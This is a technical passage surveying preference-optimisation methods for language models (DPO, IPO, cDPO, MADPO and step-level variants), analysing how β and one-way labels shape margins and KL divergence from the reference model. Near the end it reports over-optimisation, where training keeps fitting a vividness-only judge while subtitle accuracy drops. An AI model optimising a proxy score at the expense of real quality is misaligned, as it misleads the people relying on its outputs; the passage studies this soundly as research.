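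Even with billions of parameters, a language model can't adjust every step in every context separately. Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds variables to the loss to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. It matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, addresses a different error, which is assuming the wrong curve from score differences to choice probabilities. He leaves the curve unspecified and proves that the learned policy still approaches the optimum, but his method assumes that one number summarises each comparison.

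### Labels that always go one way

Many step labels contain no disagreement at all. A correctness check never prefers the faulty step, and a ranking by rollout counts, once made, always puts the same step first. To see what this does to DPO, let $p$ be the share of labels that favour A, and let $\Delta$ be A's log-ratio minus B's. The average loss for the pair and its slope are

$$L(\Delta) = -p\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = \beta\big[\sigma(\beta\Delta) - p\big].$$

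The slope of the loss is zero when $\beta\Delta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With $p = 0.8$ the best margin is $1.386/\beta$, so doubling β halves it. With $p = 1$ there is no solution, because σ is always below 1. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and the probability of B approaches zero. This happens at every positive β, so β affects only how fast training approaches the optimum, not where the optimum is.

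Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this argument in 2023 and tested it on three options with a consistent ranking and one label per pair. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top option at every β they tried. They point out that small samples cause the same problem even when opinions differ. A single label is always unanimous, and if 80% of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time.

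In a language model, similar pairs partly solve the small-sample problem. When labellers disagree, some labels on similar pairs conflict, and a network that treats those pairs alike can't increase every margin. Correctness labels don't conflict like this, so nothing in the data limits the margins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has less of this problem because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite.

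### A squared loss

Their remedy, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the Bradley–Terry score with the probability of beating a randomly drawn rival. This is never more than 1, so one-way labels can't make it infinite. For a winner and a loser with margin Δ, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\Delta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2.$$

(The original paper writes τ for β.) If a share $p$ of the labels favours A, the best margin for the pair is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$, which stays finite at $p = 1$:

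| Labels favouring A | DPO: β × best margin | IPO: β × best margin |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.405 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.386 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 0.49 |
| 100% | No limit | 0.50 |

If the reference gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and A always wins, IPO gives A a probability of 0.993 at β = 0.1, 0.731 at β = 0.5 and 0.562 at β = 2. In the pens example, where β = 0.1, the target margin is 5 and the margin has already reached 7, so IPO would lower it while DPO would keep raising it.

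A fixed margin may be too small to correct the reference model's mistakes. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a pair can have zero IPO loss while the policy still assigns the worse item a higher probability. The reference model gives the wrong answer about the pens a log-probability 2.0 higher than the correct one. At β = 0.5 the target margin is only 1, so a policy with zero loss would still give the wrong answer a log-probability 1.0 higher. Step-DPO's rejected steps are errors that the model itself wrote, so this situation may be common.

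IPO also sets the same target for a trivial slip and a fatal error if both always lose. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between two outputs but not how far each one moves from the reference.

The optimum still depends on how pairs are sampled. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives it as an explicit function of the preferences, the reference policy and the sampling scheme. Suppose step A always beats step B, and both always beat step C. If all pairs are equally common, A's margin over C is $0.667/\beta$. The margin falls to $0.5/\beta$ if a method keeps only the best and worst steps, A and C.

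### Soft labels and early stopping

Conservative DPO (cDPO) keeps the logistic loss but assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong. For a pair in which the same option is always preferred, this is the loss above with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$, so the best margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, which again depends on β. The tests of autoregressive DPO include an unrelated token-weighting method that is also abbreviated cDPO.

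The limit is very loose, though. At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the best margin is 22, which lets training multiply the odds of the better step by about 3.5 billion. A larger ε gives a tighter limit, but then the loss treats many correct labels as doubtful. The same ε applies to both obvious errors and close calls.

Rollouts could provide a separate soft label for each pair, such as the 59% needed for the optimal policy in the tree, but these labels would be noisy with only a few rollouts per step. The form of the loss also matters. GAPO, one of the objectives compared in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026), uses a soft label $\hat p$ only to multiply the margin by $2\hat p - 1$, so for any $\hat p$ above 0.5 the loss still keeps falling as the margin grows.

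Developers can also simply stop training. Kruzhilov models this by assuming that a pair stops changing once the slope of its loss falls below some threshold $g$. The final margin is then

$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{\beta}{g} - 1\Big).$$

At β = 0.1, a threshold of 0.01 gives a margin of 22, and a threshold of 0.001 gives 46. Early stopping is easy to implement, but it makes the distance from the reference depend on the learning rate and the length of the run. It also ends training for every pair at once, when some margins may be far too large and others still too small. The training loss doesn't show when to stop, because it is still falling.

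### A model of labellers or a ranking loss

One defence of the logistic loss is that it describes how labellers choose. DPO's theorems depend on this being true, because they derive the optimal policy from the exact frequencies of the labels. It isn't true of correctness labels, because no finite scores fit them.

The loss can also be seen as just a good way to put items in order. Feng and colleagues note that researchers often use it for ranking without mentioning Bradley–Terry. Sun and colleagues argue in detail that a reward model that picks the best of several responses needs only the right order, so any increasing function of the true score will do. Their argument allows labellers' error rates to follow any curve, as long as errors become less likely when the true scores are further apart. It still requires a single true order, so cyclic preferences remain a problem.

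DPO needs the sizes of the score differences as well as the order of the scores, because the policy's probabilities depend on those sizes. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving β. Stretching the scores unevenly without changing their order can change which early step is best, because a step's value is an average over the outcomes that may follow.

In *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025) train networks to plan delivery routes and factory schedules, and they label pairs of solutions by computing which is better. The labels are consistent, the same solution in a pair always wins, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant doesn't change them. Pan and colleagues count this last property as an advantage, because ordinary reinforcement learning slows down as the differences between good solutions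 shrink. But the optimal policy for their objective is proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, where α is the weight on randomness. Multiplying the rewards changes this policy but not the labels, so the labels can't identify it. The method still beat existing reinforcement-learning algorithms. That result, like the accuracy gains from Step-DPO and similar methods, supports the logistic loss as a way of ranking solutions.

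### The weakest assumption in each method

| Method | Who or what labels | What the label compares | Assumption most at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPL for robots | The regret model, or people | Two segments, often from different states | One score: people may judge return or outcome instead of regret |
| Autoregressive DPO | Whoever judged the whole answers | Whole answers, with the label copied to every piece | Independent labels |
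| Step-DPO | A person or GPT-4, with known answers | A correct and a faulty next step | Logistic noise: labels always go one way |
| Stepwise DPO from rollouts | A program that counts successes | Two next steps after the same prefix | Logistic noise: the higher estimate always wins |
| Self-rewarding steps | The model in training | Candidate steps, two at a time | Independent labels: the judge can repeat its errors |
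| Full-Step-DPO | Known answers and a scoring model | Whole solutions, with a weight for each step | Logistic noise: correct solutions always win |
| 2D-DPO | GPT-4o | Sentences scored on five aspects | One score |
| ALPO | Qwen3-14B | Translations of one subtitle line | Logistic noise: the higher-scoring line always wins |
| M-DPO | Known answers | Whole dialogues with a tool | Logistic noise: correct answers always win |
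| SDPO | GPT-4o | Two stretches of dialogue after the same history | One score: the partner's replies also affect the rating |
| CSO | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and known answers | Two actions after the same history | Logistic noise: the verified action always wins |
| D3PO | People | Finished images, with the label copied to every denoising step | Independent labels |
| SPO | A model trained on many people's choices | Two candidates from one noisy image | One shared scale |
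| DenseDPO | People or automatic judges | The same second of two aligned videos | One shared scale with people, independent labels with o3 |

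## How β sets the distance from the reference model

The best policy for DPO's objective multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If β is very large, every factor is close to 1 and the policy stays at the reference. If β is very small, the output with the highest reward takes nearly all the probability. The toy case with three answers, whose reference probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and whose rewards are 0, 1 and 2, shows the change:

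| β | A | B | C | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.569 | 0.315 | 0.116 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.279 | 0.379 | 0.343 | 0.297 |
| 0.5 | 0.072 | 0.268 | 0.660 | 1.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.301 |

When β is large, the divergence is roughly the variance of the reward under the reference model divided by $2\beta^2$, so doubling β cuts it to about a quarter. When β is small, the divergence levels off. It can't exceed the negative log of the best answer's probability under the reference model, which is −log 0.1 = 2.303 here.

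Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their relative probabilities from the reference model. If every correct solution has a reward of 1 and every wrong one has a reward of 0, a tiny β therefore gives a model that produces almost only correct solutions, in the same proportions as the reference model. Its divergence from the reference model is about minus the natural logarithm of the reference model's success rate, which is 0.6 for a success rate of 55% and 6.9 for one success in a thousand attempts.

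### The scale of the rewards

Multiplying every reward by a number $c$ turns $e^{r/\beta}$ into $e^{cr/\beta}$, the same as dividing β by $c$. For example, scoring a correct answer as 10 at β = 1 leads to the same policy as scoring it as 1 at β = 0.1. We therefore need to know the scale of the rewards to interpret a value of β.

In DPO, the preference labels set the scale of the reward. Suppose labellers' errors have size $s$, so that the better output wins with probability $\sigma((r_w - r_l)/s)$, and let $\lambda$ be the weight we want on the KL penalty. Kruzhilov shows that the $\beta$ in the DPO loss is then $\lambda/s$. We can estimate only the ratio $(r_w - r_l)/s$ from the labels, because halving $s$ has the same effect on them as doubling the reward gap.

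For example, if ordinary labellers prefer one of two answers 73% of the time, the log-odds are 1 and the target margin for DPO at β = 0.1 is 10. If experts compare the same two answers and prefer that one 88% of the time, the log-odds are 2 and the target margin is 20. Keeping the margin at 10 would require β = 0.2.

### Smaller β, slower training

Lai and colleagues describe β in the usual way, as controlling the distance from the reference model, but it also affects how fast training moves. The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin Δ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which is $-\beta/2$ at the start of training. When labels are mixed, halving β doubles the margin that minimises the loss and halves the initial speed of training towards it. Plain gradient descent then needs about four times as many updates to reach that margin.

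The usual description fits Step-DPO poorly, because its labels always go one way and β then affects only the speed.

In Kruzhilov's model of early stopping, the final margin is $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\frac{\beta}{g}-1)$, where $g$ is the slope at which a pair stops changing. The slope starts at $\beta/2$, so the model predicts no movement if β is $2g$ or less. As β increases beyond $2g$, the margin rises to a peak near $\beta = 4.6g$ and then falls. With $g = 0.01$, the predicted margin is 0 at β = 0.02, about 28 at β = 0.046, 22 at β = 0.1 and 7.8 at β = 0.5.

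To test this prediction, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between whole answers, using plain gradient descent with a fixed peak learning rate. These are some of the results, measured on held-out pairs:

| β | KL divergence per token | Mean margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.042 | 16.2 |
| 0.001 | 0.353 | 28.1 |
| 0.002 | 0.833 | 122 |
| 0.0025 | 1.00 | 152 |
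| 0.005 | 0.842 | 120 |
| 0.01 | 0.540 | 75.1 |
| 0.04 | 0.130 | 29.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.019 | 14.9 |

As predicted, the divergence rose and then fell as β increased. From about 0.003 upwards, which includes the usual range of roughly 0.01 to 0.2, a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference. The common assumption that a larger β has this effect fails only at values well below the usual range.

The model is less accurate in its details. The position of the peak implies a threshold of about 0.0006, so the policy should not move away from the reference model at β = 0.001. But the run at that value reached a divergence of 0.353, more than the 0.290 at β = 0.02. The mean margins are also only about a third of those predicted. Kruzhilov treats the formula as an upper bound for a single pair and uses only the shape of its curve.

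Most developers would not notice the slowdown, because they train with Adam or AdamW. These optimisers divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a constant factor of β cancels. It stops cancelling only when the gradient is so small that a tiny constant in the denominator matters. In Kruzhilov's logs, early updates fell to half their normal size at a β of about 0.00001 for one model and 0.0000007 for another. Ma and colleagues trained SDPO with AdamW at β = 0.1, far above either value.

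### Equal losses and different policies

The DPO loss contains only the product βΔ. A margin of 100 at β = 0.01 and a margin of 50 at β = 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313. To see how much this can hide, Kruzhilov trained two models on UltraFeedback, a set of preferences between whole answers, and halved the learning rate when doubling β. These are the results after six passes through the data, averaged over four runs:

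| β | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL divergence per token | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.814 | 48.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.278 | 62.4 |

Anyone choosing β by validation loss would see no difference between the two models. But the first had moved about three times as far from the reference model, and its length-adjusted win rate was almost 14 points lower. It was also worse, though by only one or two points, at following instructions that a program can check.

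This looks like over-optimisation, in which a policy keeps changing to fit the preference data after its answers have stopped improving. During the last two passes, the first model's divergence rose from 0.706 to 0.814, while its validation loss fell by only 0.0006. Win rates at many values of β would strengthen the evidence, and the gap might be smaller with a judge other than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

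Training losses do not always match this closely. They were nearly equal again on HelpSteer3, where one policy's divergence from the reference model was about ten times the other's. But a pair of runs on a noisier dialogue dataset had visibly different training losses.

Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by β and subtracting a constant:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}.$$

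This loss has the same minimum as DPO's, but its slope at the start is −1/2 for every β. Its value also depends on the margin itself, so it differed by a factor of about two between the two UltraFeedback runs. With plain gradient descent, it makes the same updates as DPO with an adjusted learning rate. Kruzhilov also found no significant difference in the results of eight paired runs, so it isn't a way to train better models. As β approaches zero, the loss becomes −Δ/2, which falls without limit as the margin grows.

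All these experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, trained through small sets of added weights, and compared only complete answers.

### How departures add up over steps

The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of its steps' log-ratios. Averaging both sides over answers that the policy writes gives the chain rule for the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_k \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y_{<k})\big)\Big].$$

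In the tree with first steps A and B, the reference model chooses each step half the time, then finishes correctly with probability 0.8 after A and 0.3 after B. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy's choice of first step contributes 0.064 to its divergence from the reference model. The second step has a divergence of 0.124 after A and 0.450 after B. The policy chooses A 67.7% of the time and B 32.3% of the time, so the second step contributes 0.229 on average, for a total of 0.293.

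Departures too small to notice at one step can add up to a large total. A divergence of 0.01 per token comes to 10 over a thousand tokens. In the HelpSteer3 experiment, the divergence of 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 would come to 162 over a 300-token answer.

The chain rule averages the divergence over prefixes written by the policy, but the pairs in a fixed dataset follow prefixes written by an earlier model. The total divergence can therefore be high even when the divergence on the training prefixes is low, because the trained model may reach other prefixes and diverge more from the reference model there.

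How the total divergence grows with the number of steps depends on the reward. The optimal policy's reward after the penalty can't be lower than the reference model's reward, so β times its divergence can't exceed the gain in average reward. If the reward for a whole solution is at most 1, the divergence is at most $1/\beta$, however many steps the solution has. Scoring steps by the reference model's success rate preserves this limit, because the changes in success rate along a solution can't add up to more than 1.

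If every step has an independent score, the total reward grows with the number of steps, and so can the policy's divergence from the reference model. Suppose a model translates 35 subtitle lines, choosing for each line between two translations that are equally likely under the reference model and have scores 0.5 apart. At β = 0.5, the divergence is 0.111 for one line and 3.9 for all 35. β would have to be about six times as large to bring the total back down to 0.111. A developer who switches from scoring whole outputs to scoring each part can therefore let the policy drift much further without changing β.

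### The tree at three values of β

In the tree, the effect of β also depends on how the steps are labelled. The next table compares the optimal policy for whole answers with the policy obtained by using the reference model's success rates as Bradley–Terry scores for the first step. In both policies, the second step is optimal when a correct answer earns a reward of 1.

| β | Probability of A, whole-answer optimum | Probability of A, success-rate scores | Total KL, whole-answer optimum | Total KL, success-rate scores |
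|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.727 | 0.993 | 0.597 | 0.883 |
| 0.5 | 0.677 | 0.731 | 0.293 | 0.323 |
| 2 | 0.560 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 0.030 |

At β = 2, the penalty is so strong that the two policies are almost the same. Training barely changes the second step, and the success rate after B rises only from 0.3 to 0.414. The reference model's success rates are therefore nearly the right scores.

At β = 0.1, the policy can raise B's success rate to 99.99% by changing the second step. The whole-answer optimum is very close to the reference model restricted to correct answers. Of all the reference model's answers, 40% are correct and start with A, and 15% are correct and start with B, so A's share of the correct answers is 40/55, or 0.727. Lowering β further would not noticeably raise A's probability.

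The success-rate scores are still based on B failing 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, their gap of 0.5 multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.5/0.1} = e^5$, or about 148. The resulting policy is further from the reference but almost no more accurate, because both policies answer correctly more than 99.99% of the time.

This comparison assumes that the model can learn to recover from a bad step. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy would succeed 96% of the time even from a prefix where the reference model succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But eight reference-model rollouts from that prefix have less than a 1% chance of including even one success to learn from. When the model can't learn to recover from a bad step, avoiding that step is sensible, so success-rate scores may be the better practical guide at small β.

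### Why published values of β are not comparable

In theory, the same β applies to a token, a reasoning step and a whole answer, since β times the log-ratio always measures reward plus the change in soft value. The values in published experiments nevertheless differ:

| Method | β | The log-ratio that β multiplies | Other multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 by default | A whole answer | None |
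| Step-DPO | 0.4, except for 72-billion-parameter models | One reasoning step | None |
| Autoregressive DPO | 1 in the main comparison, 0.5 the lowest value tested | Each of 256 pieces, with its own σ | None |
| 2D-DPO | 0.2 | One sentence, with its own σ | A weight for each sentence, averaging 1 |
| ALPO | Rises with the score gap | One subtitle line | A weight for each line |
| SDPO | 0.1 | All the agent's turns in a segment, usually two | None |

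We can't rank the methods by this column, partly because they compare sequences of different lengths. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every preferred token by 0.02 and lowers that of every rejected token by 0.02. For two 30-token reasoning steps, the margin is 1.2, and Step-DPO applies σ to 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. For two 300-token answers, the margin is 12, and DPO applies σ to 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Step-DPO's β is four times as large, but the same change per token has less effect on its loss.

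The right β also depends on how the steps are labelled. In the tree at β = 0.5, 90% of labels from single rollouts favour A, when only 59% should. DPO would need β = 3.0 to learn the optimal probability for A from these labels, and that value would suit only the first step. At the second step, a correct finish always beats a wrong one, so no value of β gives the optimal probabilities.

Multipliers can also make the effective β differ greatly from the stated value. In a four-turn dialogue with γ = 0.5, DMPO gives the last turn a weight of 0.067, so a β of 0.1 acts there like 0.0067. (In their appendix, Ma and colleagues omit a factor of $\gamma^t$ from DMPO's weight, although the formula they start from implies it, and their version would give the last turn a weight of 0.533.) Full-Step-DPO's weights divide a typical step's update by roughly the number of steps, while Diffusion-DPO multiplies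 β by the number of denoising steps.

Sweeps of β with partial outputs have covered few values, three for autoregressive DPO and five for 2D-DPO. Both sweeps measured test scores, which show whether a setting works but not how far the policy moved from the reference model.

### A different β for each pair

A single β may suit some pairs better than others. Earlier work on whole answers found that pairs with an obvious winner did best with a large β, which limits overfitting, and pairs with a subtle difference did best with a small one. β-DPO, a method from 2024, therefore adjusts β for each training batch:

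$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \beta\big[1 + m(\bar\Delta - \Delta_0)\big],$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the batch's average margin, $\Delta_0$ is a threshold and $m$ lies between 0 and 1.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that β-DPO still uses one β for easy and hard pairs in the same batch, and that this β can become negative. For example, if β = 0.1, $m = 0.5$ and the average margin is 3 below the threshold, $\beta_{\text{batch}}$ is −0.05 and training would favour the rejected answers. β-DPO also leaves out some pairs whose margins are far from the threshold, which may discard useful data.

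Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and uses it to estimate the reward difference $h$ for each pair. It then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

$$w = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},$$

where $c$ is above 1 for small differences and below 1 for large ones. To see how this imitates a change in β, take a pair with $h = 0.5$ and $c = 2$. About 62% of labels favour the better answer. The weights are 1.17 for those labels and 0.71 for the rest, so training behaves as if 73% favoured it. The best margin doubles, just as it would if we halved β.

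The method is much less effective at restraining easy pairs. If the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, MADPO sets the weight to 1, because the formula would otherwise give a huge weight to what may be a labelling mistake. For a pair with $h = 3$ and $c = 0.5$, the intended target for βΔ is 1.5, but the actual target is 2.85, hardly below the original 3, because the rare labels that favour the worse answer keep their full weight. With this rule, MADPO can't lower the target by more than log 2, or 0.69, whatever the value of $c$.

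In tests on summaries of Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter model, Rho reports that MADPO beat β-DPO in net win rate by about 5 points at ordinary sampling temperatures and by 11.3 points at the highest temperature. Giving hard pairs more weight produced most of the improvement, as the calculation above would suggest. The comparison covers only whole outputs. If the labels for a pair of steps always favoured the same step, changing the pair's weight would change how fast the model trains but wouldn't limit the margin.

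ALPO adapts β for parts of an output, raising it with the score gap, in line with the findings for whole answers. Vividness fell slightly when Cui and colleagues fixed β, which suggests that the adjustment helped a little. Why it helped is uncertain, because a larger β both limits a pair's final margin and gives the pair a larger share of the early updates. Adam doesn't remove this second effect, since it rescales the combined gradient and leaves each pair's share unchanged.

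Step-APO does nearly the opposite, training longer on plan steps with a wide gap in value, and it also improved results. A wide gap in value may mark an important decision in the plan, whereas a wide gap in vividness may only mean that the comparison is easy, so a rule that works for one kind of step may not work for another.

Over-optimisation also occurs with segment-level labels. For example, longer ALPO training made subtitles more vivid but less accurate. The judge that chose the training pairs scored only vividness, so neither its scores nor the training loss would have shown the drop in accuracy. Cui and colleagues found it because they measured accuracy separately.
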